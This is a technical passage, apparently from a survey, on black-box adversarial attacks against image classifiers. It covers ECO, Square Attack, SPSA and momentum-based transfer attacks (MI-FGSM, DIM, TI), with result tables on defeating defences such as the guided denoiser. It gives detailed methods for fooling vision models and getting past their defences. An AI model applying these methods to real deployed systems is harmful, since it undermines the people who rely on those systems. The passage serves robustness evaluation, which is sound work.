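Every pixel has its own term and its own limit of ε, so the attacker can choose each dᵢ separately. The total is largest when dᵢ is +ε wherever the slope is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. The images within the budget form a box with one dimension per pixel value, and the best choice is one of its corners. In the two-pixel SPSA example, where the attacker lowered 3x₁ − x₂ from (20, 50) with a budget of 4, the lowest value is −6, at the corner (16, 54).

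FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to pick a corner once, and PGD solves the same problem again at every step with a new gradient. ECO searches the corners without using gradients, choosing either +ε or −ε for each pixel.

Real networks are not linear, so the best point need not be a corner. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most of the pixel changes ended at the limits. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70.43% of the changes in 1,000 adversarial examples from the AutoAttack package were at +ε or −ε. These results support restricting the search to corners as a rule of thumb, but AutoAttack, a strong attack, left nearly 30% of the changes between those limits.

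Searching only the corners does no harm in the staircase example, where rounding kept PGD from detecting the slope. The corners for the single pixel are 93 and 109, and the classifier is wrong at 109, so ECO would find the error in two queries. But it would miss an error that existed only between 104 and 107.

### A set of raised pixels

Choosing a sign for every pixel is the same as choosing the set S of pixels to raise, with all the others lowered. Moon and colleagues write the loss as a function of that set:

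F(S) = f( x + ε Σ over i in S of eᵢ − ε Σ over i not in S of eᵢ )

Here f is the loss and eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and therefore 2³⁰⁷² possible sets of them. That is too many to try, so the attack has to build a good set piece by piece.

The natural measure of a piece is its marginal gain, the amount by which the loss rises when pixel e joins the set:

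Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S)

A greedy search repeatedly adds the pixel with the largest gain and stops when no gain is positive. Such searches have good theoretical guarantees when F is submodular, which means that a pixel's gain never increases as the set grows. Formally, if A is contained in B and e is not in B, then Δ(e | A) ≥ Δ(e | B).

A classifier's loss is not submodular in general. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels that both start at 0, where ε is 1 and the loss is log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)).

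| Pixels raised | x₁ + x₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.127 |
| one | 0 | 0.693 |
| both | 2 | 2.127 |

Raising the second pixel adds 0.57 to the loss if the first is still low and 1.43 if the first is already high. This violates submodularity, which requires the gain to shrink or stay the same. The violation comes from the curvature of the loss, because on the plain sum x₁ + x₂ both gains would be 2, which submodularity allows. Cross-entropy is nearly flat while the classifier is confident and gets steeper as its confidence falls, so early changes can make later ones raise the loss more.

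Some of the theory survives. A local search, which alternates between adding and removing pixels until neither raises the loss, ends at a set that no single change of sign can improve. This holds whether or not F is submodular. If F is submodular and never negative, then either the final set or its complement (every sign reversed) also reaches at least a third of the highest possible loss. For a function that is only roughly submodular, Moon and colleagues prove a weaker version:

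max( F(S), F(V∖S) ) ≥ ⅓ ( F(C) + ξλ )

V is the set of all pixels, C is the best possible set, and λ is an index that falls below zero when gains grow (about −0.9 in the two-pixel example). The bound requires the bracket to be at least zero. The factor ξ counts pairs of pixels, so it quickly becomes large. For example, if there are 192 choices and S and C each raise 96, with 48 in common, ξ is 9,168, and an index of −0.001 subtracts about 9 from the bracket. A cross-entropy of 9 already means that the true class has a probability of about one in eight thousand, so for realistic networks the bound can easily guarantee nothing. Even when the bound applies, a third of the highest loss may not be enough to change the label.

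The better argument for the method is that, on 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy insertion generally reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, and local search reached a slightly higher loss.

### Lazy updates and shrinking blocks

An ordinary greedy search measures every remaining gain again before each addition. With 192 candidates, this could take 18,528 queries, nearly all of the 20,000 that Moon and colleagues allow per CIFAR-10 image. ECO uses a lazy version that dates from 1978:

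1. Measure the gain of every candidate once and sort the candidates by gain.
2. Take the one at the top and measure its gain again, since the set may have changed.
3. If the new gain is positive and still beats the stored gain of the next candidate, add the candidate to the set. If it no longer beats the next one, put the candidate back in the list with its new gain.
4. Stop when the best gain is zero or negative.

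Suppose three candidates have gains of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The attack adds the first and remeasures the second, whose gain is now 0.3. Because 0.3 is still more than 0.1, the attack adds the second without querying the third. This shortcut is safe under submodularity, because the third candidate's gain cannot have risen above its stored 0.1. Otherwise, that gain could have grown to 0.6 unnoticed, in which case the attack adds candidates in a poor order or stops too soon.

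A deletion pass follows the same steps in reverse. It looks for raised candidates that would increase the loss if lowered again, which can repair some early mistakes. At the end of the round, the attack compares the set with its complement and keeps whichever has the higher loss.

ECO starts by dividing each colour channel into square blocks and giving all the pixels in a block the same sign, because neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike. On CIFAR-10 the blocks are 4 by 4, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 candidates instead of 3,072 for single pixels. After a round of insertion and deletion, the attack splits each block into four, and the new blocks inherit the old signs. The next round therefore has 768 candidates and starts from the perturbation already found. A further split reaches single pixels. On ImageNet the attack searches a 256 by 256 grid with blocks of 32 by 32, which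 again gives 192 candidates, and stretches the result to the size of the image. Most attacks finish while the blocks are still large.

To save more queries, Moon and colleagues process the blocks in batches of 64, so the attack starts changing the image before it has measured every gain. They also run only one round of insertion and deletion at each block size. An attack that stops at the query limit may therefore not have reached even the local optimum that the theory guarantees.

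### Results against NES, Bandits and PGD

Moon and colleagues compared ECO with two attacks that estimate gradients, NES and Bandits. NES is nearly the same as SPSA but uses Gaussian directions. According to *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019), its designers intended it for attackers with limited queries and also tested it on Google's commercial image-recognition service. Bandits extends NES by carrying gradient information from one step to the next and by assuming that the gradient is similar at neighbouring pixels.

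The CIFAR-10 test used an adversarially trained network, 1,000 images it classified correctly, ε = 8/255, and at most 20,000 queries. The ImageNet test used Inception v3 with ordinary training, 10,000 correctly classified images, ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at most 10,000 queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 images fooled | Mean queries | ImageNet images fooled | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
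| PGD, 20 steps (white-box) | 47.2% | – | 99.9% | – |
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 80.3% | 1,660 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 94.9% | 1,030 |
| ECO | 48.0% | 1,261 | 98.5% | 722 |

The average query counts include only successful attacks, which puts the stronger attacks at a disadvantage because they also succeed on harder images, which take more queries. On the CIFAR-10 images where NES succeeded, ECO needed 247 queries on average, Bandits 520 and NES 2,872.

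ECO beats PGD on CIFAR-10 by only eight images in a thousand, so the two are best treated as equal. Matching PGD is still a strong result for an attack that sees only scores. Uesato and colleagues also came close to PGD on such a network with SPSA, but they used up to 1.6 million queries per image. The two tests used different images and code, so the comparison is rough, but those differences are too small to explain the gap in queries.

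The low figure for NES is weak evidence about gradient estimation in general. Moon and colleagues tuned their baselines and searched over four settings for NES on CIFAR-10, but the best version used 100 directions, fewer than the earlier SPSA tests used. With a limit of 20,000 queries, more directions would have meant fewer steps, a tradeoff that ECO avoids.

ECO can also fail when the perturbation budget is small. When Moon and colleagues lowered ε to 0.01 on ImageNet, ECO fooled the network on 81.3% of the images, compared with 72.4% for Bandits and 48.2% for NES. PGD succeeded on 99.5%, so almost all of ECO's failures were due to the attack's limitations rather than the network's robustness.

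### What ECO adds to SPSA

ECO has no step size, probe distance δ or number of directions to tune, so a tester has few settings to get wrong. The main one is the initial block size. Moon and colleagues tried blocks with sides of 32, 64 and 128 on ImageNet, and the success rate stayed high for all three. The results for Bandits varied much more with its settings. The query limit and the loss still matter for ECO.

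Rounding or fine ripples in the score can also mislead SPSA more easily than ECO, because SPSA compares scores at points close to the current image. ECO compares images in which the perturbation of a whole block has changed from −ε to +ε. At ε = 8 that is a change of 16 grey levels, whereas SPSA's paired queries differ by about 5 at its usual δ.

However, ECO cannot stop at any point in the box, as SPSA can. It also tests blocks one at a time, so it can miss an error that requires two blocks to change together when either change alone lowers the loss. Against randomised defences, ECO may set a block's sign from one noisy comparison, whereas SPSA averages out much of the noise over thousands of directions. A tester can send each image several times and average the scores, but this increases the number of queries proportionally.

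Saturated probabilities defeat both SPSA and ECO, because they make SPSA's gradient estimate and all of ECO's marginal gains zero. A defence that survives both attacks has therefore passed two tests that are fairly different but not independent.

### Square Attack

Most testers now use a simpler method. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) replaced the stored gains and the fixed grid with random search. At each step, the attack picks a square at a random position in the current image and a random sign for each colour channel. Inside the square, it sets each channel to +ε or −ε relative to the original image, according to that sign. It then queries the classifier once and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen.

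The search begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random combination of +ε and −ε. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a parameter p sets the first square to 5% of the image's area, which makes it about 50 pixels wide, and the squares shrink to about 3 pixels wide after 10,000 queries. Like ECO, the attack stays at the corners of the box, except at pixels so dark or bright that they reach the end of their range.

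Squares work well against convolutional networks because these networks process an image through small square windows, and a change has the most effect on a window that it fills completely. With 36 pixels to change and windows of 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square fills 16 windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle fills 14, and a 3 by 12 strip fills 10. Using the same sign for every pixel of the square within a channel also helps. If the slope is roughly constant across a square of side h, equal changes add up to an effect proportional to h², whereas random signs mostly cancel and leave an effect proportional to h.

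Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on 1,000 ImageNet images with an undefended ResNet-50. All the versions fooled every image, but at very different cost:

| Shape of each change | Signs | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | independent | 401 |
| scattered pixels | one per channel | 339 |
| square | independent | 153 |
| square | one per channel | 73 |

The convergence proof covers only the version with independent signs. Using one sign for a whole square can miss some patterns. For example, if the slope alternates in sign like a chessboard, the effects inside a 2 by 2 square cancel exactly. The faster version therefore has the weaker guarantee, and ECO makes the same trade-off.

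On Inception v3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the images and needed 197 queries on average, compared with 1.5% and 722 for ECO. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the ECO figures from the ECO paper, so the two attacks were not tested on the same sample of images. They also found that the Bandits code omitted a normalisation step when it selected the correctly classified images. With this bug fixed, Bandits failed on 3.4% of images on Inception v3, less than the 5.1% implied by the success rate in the ECO paper, so ECO's margin over Bandits may be smaller than it first appeared.

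More important for testing defences are the results on networks with masked gradients. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are two training methods that had looked robust until attackers ran PGD from thousands of starting points. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked MNIST networks trained with each, at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy left, logit pairing | Accuracy left, logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
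| PGD, one run | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Square Attack, one run | 6.1% | 2.6% |

SignHunter is the method in this table most similar to ECO. It also searches the corners on a coarse grid and then refines the grid, but it did hardly better than a single run of PGD. ECO was not tested and might have done better, but the result suggests that a search without gradients doesn't always overcome gradient masking. Square Attack can put a change anywhere and return to the same place many times, which probably helps it escape local optima where a search on a fixed grid would get stuck.

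How well a corner search works also depends on the shape of the budget. Under an l2 budget, SignHunter searches only the corners of a small box that fits inside the allowed region. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with an l2 budget of 2.5, SignHunter left accuracy at 94.9%, while a version of Square Attack designed for l2 reduced it to 2.4% and PGD with 100 restarts reduced it to 36.0%. ECO's argument about corners applies only to l∞ budgets.

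### SPSA and Square Attack on the same network

In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) ran both attacks with ε = 8/255 on a defended ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The defence is a form of single-step adversarial training, so there was reason to suspect masking.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.49% |
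| SPSA, 128 directions, 100 steps | scores | 56.59% |
| Square Attack | scores | 53.62% |
| PGD, 500 steps | white-box | 53.08% |
| GAMA-PGD, 100 steps | white-box | 47.76% |
| AutoAttack | package | 47.30% |

Sriramanan and colleagues used Square Attack for all their other gradient-free tests because it beat SPSA by three percentage points. Their own attack, GAMA-PGD, adds a term that smooths the loss during the early steps.

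That was reasonable, but the comparison does not show that Square Attack beats SPSA at its best. The SPSA in that comparison used 128 directions, 1/64 as many as Uesato and colleagues used, so its gradient estimates were mostly error even with up to 25,600 queries per image. Square Attack is the better choice for a tester with limited computing time, but a tester who can use thousands of directions has less reason to prefer it.

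The table also shows that attacks can agree closely and still overestimate robust accuracy. Square Attack and 500-step PGD work on unrelated principles, yet they gave accuracies within about half a percentage point of each other. Sriramanan and colleagues read the Square Attack result as a sign that masking does not explain the network's robustness. They are probably right, since no gradient-free attack did better than the white-box ones. But AutoAttack showed that both accuracy figures were about six points too high.

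On MNIST, Square Attack was instead the stronger attack. A network trained with FBF, another single-step method, kept 91.37% accuracy under 500-step PGD and 79.66% under Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it found errors on more than a tenth of the images that the white-box PGD attack had missed, which suggests gradient masking.

### Score-based attacks up to 2026

The basic problem has changed little. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still defines success as reaching a negative margin within a fixed number of queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides score-based attacks into those that estimate a gradient and those that search at random, such as Square Attack. Some newer attacks add a second model to guide the search.

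GreedyPixel goes back to choosing signs for single pixels. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels and keeps the one with the lowest margin. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 queries. A pass over a 224 × 224 ImageNet image would take 401,408, so the order in which the attack visits the pixels matters a great deal. GreedyPixel sets that order using the gradients of a separate model that the attacker has full access to, and it works best when that model is adversarially trained.

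Wang and colleagues argue that block-based attacks can never guarantee the best perturbation, however many queries they use, because blocks cover only some of the possible patterns. This objection applies to Square Attack on large images, where the squares never become smaller than about 3 pixels. It applies less to ECO, which splits its blocks down to single pixels if it has enough queries. The guarantee for their own attack, GreedyPixel, is also local, meaning that when the attack ends, no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further. ECO has much the same theoretical guarantee, and with either attack, a combination of several changes might still lower the margin.

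The second model saves queries when the pixels important to it are also important to the target. If a defence makes the target rely on different pixels, the pixel order may be no better than a random one, and a run that stops early will then understate the errors.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and steers those steps with the target's scores. In a small experiment in the paper, an attack that used NES to estimate the target's gradient from 8 queries per step fooled the target in only 10% of 100 runs, because every denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. A transfer attack succeeded 29% of the time, and the best of the guided methods fooled the target every time. The target was a small network trained on artificial data, so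 these rates don't show how well the attacks would work on real image classifiers.

The paper also adapts six older attacks from BlackboxBench to search the compressed representation inside the diffusion model instead of the pixels. It measures the quality of the resulting images. To check a claim about an l∞ budget, a tester would have to confirm separately that each image stays within ε of the original.

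## How are momentum attacks tuned to fool a model the attacker cannot see?

SPSA and ECO need the target's scores at every step. A transfer attack follows the gradients of a source model instead, so masked gradients in the target do not hinder the search. The attack works if the images that fool the source also fool the target.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, say that attacks transfer because different models tend to have similar decision boundaries around an image. These boundaries are the surfaces in pixel space where a model's label changes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, hypothesize that the boundaries are similar because the models learned from the same training images.

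The boundaries are similar but not identical. A network can also misclassify small regions near an image that other models classify correctly, and an attack that ends in one of these regions fools the source model but few others. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, with the source model as the training data and the target model as the test data. They built adversarial examples on Inception v3, with ε = 16, from 1,000 ImageNet images that all the tested models had classified correctly. The table gives the share of these examples that fooled each model.

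| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Iterative FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start. It fooled the source model on every image but fooled the unseen models less often than single-step FGSM did. Its success on the unseen models fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

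### The momentum update

The momentum attack, usually called MI-FGSM or MIM, keeps a running sum g of past gradients and moves each pixel according to the sign of that sum:

g ← μ g + ∇J(x) / ‖∇J(x)‖₁

x ← x + α sign(g)

J is the source model's cross-entropy loss, which the attack tries to raise, and ‖∇J(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The running sum g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With T steps of size α = ε/T, the total change to the image cannot exceed the budget ε.

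Suppose an attack starts from two pixels with values (100, 100) and uses ε = 8, four steps of size 2 and μ = 1. If the first gradient is (3, −1), its absolute values add up to 4, so the normalised gradient is (0.75, −0.25). This is also the value of g, and the image moves to (102, 98). If the gradient there is (−1, −4), its first component has changed sign. Dividing by 5 gives (−0.2, −0.8), and adding this to the previous g gives g = (0.55, −1.05). The first component of g is still positive, so the image moves to (104, 96). Iterative FGSM would have followed the new gradient alone to (100, 96), undoing its first move on the first pixel.

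If the normalised slope at the first pixel stayed at −0.2 in a longer run, g would fall to 0.35, then 0.15, then −0.05, and the pixel would turn back at the fifth step. With momentum, a reversal in the slope therefore changes the pixel's direction only if it lasts. Brief reversals plausibly come from fine details of the source model, which other models are less likely to share.

Normalising keeps one large gradient from dominating the sum. If the second gradient in the example were (−100, −400), adding the raw gradients would give −97 for the first pixel and immediately reverse the direction of its change. Early gradients can be far smaller than later ones because cross-entropy is nearly flat while the classifier is confident.

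Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that success on unseen models peaked near 1. When μ is 1, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far, and when μ is above 1, the oldest gradients count most. They also measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that momentum kept the direction steadier.

Their second explanation is that steadier movement makes the overall perturbation larger. In the example, the momentum attack has moved the first pixel by 4, while iterative FGSM has returned it to its starting value. With steps of ε/T, a pixel that reverses even once can't reach the edge of the budget. Momentum attacks may therefore transfer better partly because they use more of the budget.

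This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues used ε = 15 and took about 18 steps of size 1, so a pixel could reverse once and still reach the edge of the budget. Yet iterative FGSM fooled Inception v4 on only 14.8% of images, compared with 36.6% for the momentum attack. Pixels that reversed more than once would still have fallen short of the edge, so a tester could check the explanation by giving the iterative attack longer steps and projecting the result back into the budget.

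### Resizing the image and smoothing the gradient

Xie and colleagues proposed the diverse inputs method, or DIM, to prevent a perturbation from depending on the exact position and scale of the source image. At each step, the attack computes its gradient on a randomly altered copy of the image with probability p, and on the unaltered image otherwise. To make the copy, it resizes the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels, then pads it randomly with zeros to 330 pixels. With p = 0 the method has no effect, and with p = 1 the attack always uses an altered copy.

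Each step uses only one random copy. When an attack combines DIM with momentum, the running sum averages over the copies from different steps without extra computation. With Inception v3 as the source, this combination fooled Inception v4 on 63.9% of images, compared with 36.6% for momentum alone and 35.5% for DIM alone. It fooled adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 on only 7.0%.

The low success rate on defended models led to a different correction. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, mapped which parts of an image each network relied on. Undefended networks relied on similar regions, but defended ones relied on different regions, so a perturbation fitted closely to an undefended source could miss the parts that mattered to the target. They therefore looked for a perturbation that also works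 when the image shifts by a few pixels:

maximise Σ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x))

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weight wᵢⱼ is smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, computing the gradient of the sum directly would take 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step. The translation-invariant attack (TI) avoids most of this work by assuming that small shifts hardly change the network's gradient. The gradient of the sum is then a weighted average of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is the same as blurring that gradient with a small grid of weights, called a kernel.

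For example, suppose five pixels in a row have slopes 2, 3, −1, 3 and 2, and the kernel gives a pixel half the weight and each neighbour a quarter. The middle slope becomes 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1. The attack now moves that pixel in the same direction as its neighbours, instead of following a detail that may be specific to the source model.

To support the assumption, Dong and colleagues showed that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly over shifts of up to 10 pixels, but a smooth average loss does not guarantee that the gradients agree pixel by pixel. The transfer results are better evidence. With Inception v3 as the source and ε = 16, blurring the gradients raised the momentum attack's success on adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from 9.5% to 25.8%.

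### Choosing the source models

An attacker can also build each example on several source models. The momentum attack does this by averaging the models' logits and following the gradient of the resulting loss. Dong and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation that fools several models is more likely to fool another. Examples built on three undefended networks fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images when the attack averaged logits, 83.3% when it averaged probabilities and 81.9% when it averaged losses. The highest rate from a single source model in the same paper was 69.8%.

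Defended models can make better sources when the target is also defended. In the tests by Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained source lowered an adversarially trained target's accuracy by over 20 percentage points more than an ordinary source did. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) modelled attack and defence as a game and compared an attacker who could choose a defended or an undefended source with one limited to undefended sources. Having the choice made the expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet. The paper concludes that existing benchmarks have greatly underestimated transfer attacks by using only undefended sources.

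*The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that DIM can make transfer worse when the source model is robust, and it attributes most of the harm to resizing. A tester who adds an adversarially trained source should therefore also run the attack with p = 0.

### Tuning for transfer

An attack's success on its source is a poor guide to its settings. Xie and colleagues built examples on six networks and tested them on a seventh, which they had held out. These are their results with Inception v3 as the held-out model and ε = 15:

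| Attack | Fools the combined sources | Fools the held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 96.6% | 43.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with DIM | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| Momentum | 96.9% | 71.4% |
| Momentum with DIM | 90.1% | 80.7% |

A tester who judged attacks by their success on the source models would choose momentum without DIM, and success on the held-out model would be nine percentage points lower. Xie and colleagues also found that raising p increased success on held-out models and lowered it on the source models. The tester should therefore choose p, the number of steps and the kernel by how many errors the resulting attack causes on the target model.

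The number of steps and the kernel both need testing. In the ensemble tests, going from 15 steps to 31 improved transfer to undefended networks, but with momentum and DIM together it brought no gain against adversarially trained ones. Dong and colleagues found that success against defended models rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15 pixels and then levelled off, and that kernels giving less weight to larger shifts beat a uniform one. For undefended targets they used a 7 by 7 kernel, because those models rely on similar regions to the source model.

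The attack should also run for all its steps, even after it fools the source, because the target may still correctly classify an image that has only just crossed the source's boundary. The Carlini and Wagner attack has this problem because it searches for a small change that fools the source. On 1,000 images, Xie and colleagues found that it fooled the source, Inception v3, every time but transferred to Inception v4 on only 5.7%. It does not limit the change to a fixed ε, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

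No setting works best against every defence, so the tester should run several and report the worst result for the defence. When Xie and colleagues attacked leading defences from a 2017 competition, adding momentum to DIM raised success against random resizing and padding from 58.4% to 69.8%, but lowered it against the guided denoiser from 22.7% to 20.0%. The strictest count treats an image as safe only if every variant fails on it. If two variants each fool 30 images out of 100, and 10 of those images are the same, accuracy is 70% against either variant alone but 50% under the strictest count.

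### What the attacker learns from tuning

Tuning an attack against its target gives the attacker feedback that someone who can't query the model would not have. For example, the 2019 study of translation-invariant attacks tested kernel sizes on five defences, and its final results cover those five and three others, using the same 1,000 images. Its average success rate of 82% therefore partly reflects feedback from the targets. The effect was probably small, since the attack worked about equally well with any kernel larger than 15 by 15.

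A tester can freely tune the attack on the target model when testing the claim that few adversarial examples exist within ε. Every success is a real image within ε that the model misclassifies, so tuning cannot make a robust model appear weak. To test only the claim that outsiders cannot break the model, the tester should choose the settings on other models and fix them before attacking the target.

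A real attacker who knows how the defence works, as Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, can train their own copy and tune the attack on that instead of guessing. For attacks tuned without feedback, Xie and colleagues recommend p = 1 when the target is likely to be very different from any known network. A tester can report results both with and without feedback, since the gap between them shows how much the feedback helped.

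Shared training data also helps the attacker. According to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), many researchers studying transfer attacks claim that the attacker knows nothing about the target, yet train the source and target on overlapping data with the same class labels. If Xie and colleagues are right that common training data makes decision boundaries similar, this overlap would inflate the success rates. The overlap is acceptable when the aim is to find as many errors as possible, but it weakens any claim about what an attacker with no knowledge of the target could do.

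### The guided denoiser

The momentum attack and the guided denoiser both won prizes at a 2017 competition. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' report, lists the momentum attack as the winner of both attack tracks, one for causing any error and the other for producing a chosen wrong label. When Xie and colleagues tested the two against each other again, with budgets between 4 and 16, the momentum attack fooled the denoiser on only 14.9% of images.

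When Uesato and colleagues followed gradients through the whole system, its accuracy fell from 75% to 0%, which showed that the denoiser had no real robustness. Athalye and Carlini (2018) confirmed this in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using unmodified PGD at ε = 4. They also made the system return a wrong label of their choice on every image. The table shows the transfer results of Dong and colleagues, with the end-to-end result of Uesato and colleagues in the last row.

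| Attack on the denoiser | Built on | Budget ε | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception v3 | 16 | 2.1% |
| Momentum | Inception v3 | 16 | 6.9% |
| Momentum with TI | Inception v3 | 16 | 25.7% |
| DIM with TI | Inception v3 | 16 | 38.3% |
| DIM with TI | four undefended networks | 16 | 82.6% |
| PGD | denoiser and classifier together | 2 | 100% |

The first five rows are transfer attacks on the same defence with the same budget, yet their success rates range from 2.1% to 82.6%. A tester who stopped at the momentum attack would have reported accuracy above 90%. Even the best transfer attack failed on about one image in six, while PGD fooled the system every time with an eighth of the budget.

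Uesato and colleagues explain that more computation improves an attack on the source model, but even a perfect adversarial example for the source may not fool the target model, because success depends on how similar the two models are. The denoiser changes the input enough to make them different.

A source model designed to imitate the defence can also produce a weak attack. To attack random resizing and padding, the defence's inventors built a source model that averaged predictions over 21 fixed patterns. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this attack with ε = 2, the defence kept 36% accuracy, possibly because the adversarial examples overfitted the 21 patterns. Accuracy fell to about 1% when the attack drew new patterns at each step, much as Athalye and colleagues did.

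The denoiser's designers acknowledged that their white-box test assumed an attacker unaware of the defence (an "oblivious" attacker). Athalye and Carlini reply that researchers defined this attacker to show that some defences fail even against very weak opponents, and never meant surviving such an attack to be evidence of security. They add that even an attacker without access to the model may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

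### Source models trained on the defence's answers

An attacker can make the source model resemble the target by training it on labels the target assigns. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* trained its substitute models this way. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) used the method to test nine defences published in 2018 or later, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The defences included random image transformations, compression, groups of diverse networks and a network type that keeps only its strongest activations.

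Mahmood and colleagues compared two attackers. The first trained a source model on the original images and their correct labels, without querying the defence. The second sent the training images to the defence and trained the source on the labels it returned. The source then learns some of the defence's mistakes, which should bring its decision boundary closer to the defence's. Both attackers ran six white-box attacks on the source, including FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack, and submitted the resulting images to the defence. To find out how much data the second attacker needed, they repeated the test with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images.

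Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. The undefended network faced the same kind of attack, so transfer attacks that would have failed anyway don't count as improvement. But the comparison doesn't show that the other two defences are robust, since a source model trained on labels may still fail to capture the details of a complex defence.

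The method needs few queries per image when there are many images to attack. Labelling the full CIFAR-10 training set takes 50,000 queries, but the attacker can then use the same source for any number of images. ECO was allowed up to 20,000 queries for each CIFAR-10 image. The attacker also needs only labels, so flat or saturated scores don't hinder the attack.

Mahmood and colleagues left out query-only attacks, citing earlier findings that even a little randomness in the defence can defeat them. That is a reasonable way to limit a large study, but SPSA, a query-only attack, can average out much of that noise. A tester should therefore run both query-only and transfer attacks against a randomised defence.

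### Unfair comparisons and stronger attacks

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks that work without the target's parameters or gradients. They sorted the attacks by what the attacker can query, what the target returns, and the quality and amount of data the attacker starts with. They found that some papers had given their own attack more of these resources than the older attacks they compared it with. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack access to source models too, and the result overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better.

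They also object to comparing transfer attacks after the same number of steps, because some attacks compute many gradients per step and others only one. They compare attacks by running time instead, because a real attacker has limited time. Under that rule, some attacks could run for more steps and achieve higher success rates.

Averages can also mix transfer results with results on models used to build the attack. In their rerun of the competition, Xie and colleagues report that adding DIM to the momentum attack raised average success from 66.4% to 73.0%, but three of the six targets were also among the eight source models. On the three unseen defences, average success rose from 35.7% to 51.4%. The mixed average therefore overstated how well both attacks transferred and showed less than half of the improvement from DIM.

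In the largest recent comparison, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For attacks that aim for any wrong label, they built examples on ResNet-50 with ε = 16 and gave each iterative attack ten steps. They tested the examples on seven other undefended networks and five defences. Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, but the averages in this table leave it out.

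| Attack | Average, 12 unseen models | Guided denoiser | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.7% | 8.8% | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 21.7% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 33.1% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| PI-FGSM | 40.2% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.8% | 47.5% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GRA | 65.4% | 73.6% | 41.3% | 49.7% |

(DiffPure cleans each image with a diffusion model. PI-FGSM passes any part of a pixel's change that would exceed the budget on to the surrounding pixels. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using others sampled near the image, and GRA is another attack that changes how the gradient is calculated.)

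The momentum attack is no longer a strong test by itself. GRA fooled the unseen models about twice as often as the momentum attack, and its success rate against the guided denoiser was four times as high. But two other later gradient-based methods, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, had lower average success rates than the momentum attack they were meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues take such cases as a sign that some earlier papers did not compare attacks fairly.

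The ranking also changes with the defence. VMI-FGSM beats PI-FGSM on average and against the denoiser, but does much worse against DiffPure, where even single-step FGSM beats the momentum attack. A tester who chose one attack based on the overall averages could badly overestimate a particular defence's robustness.

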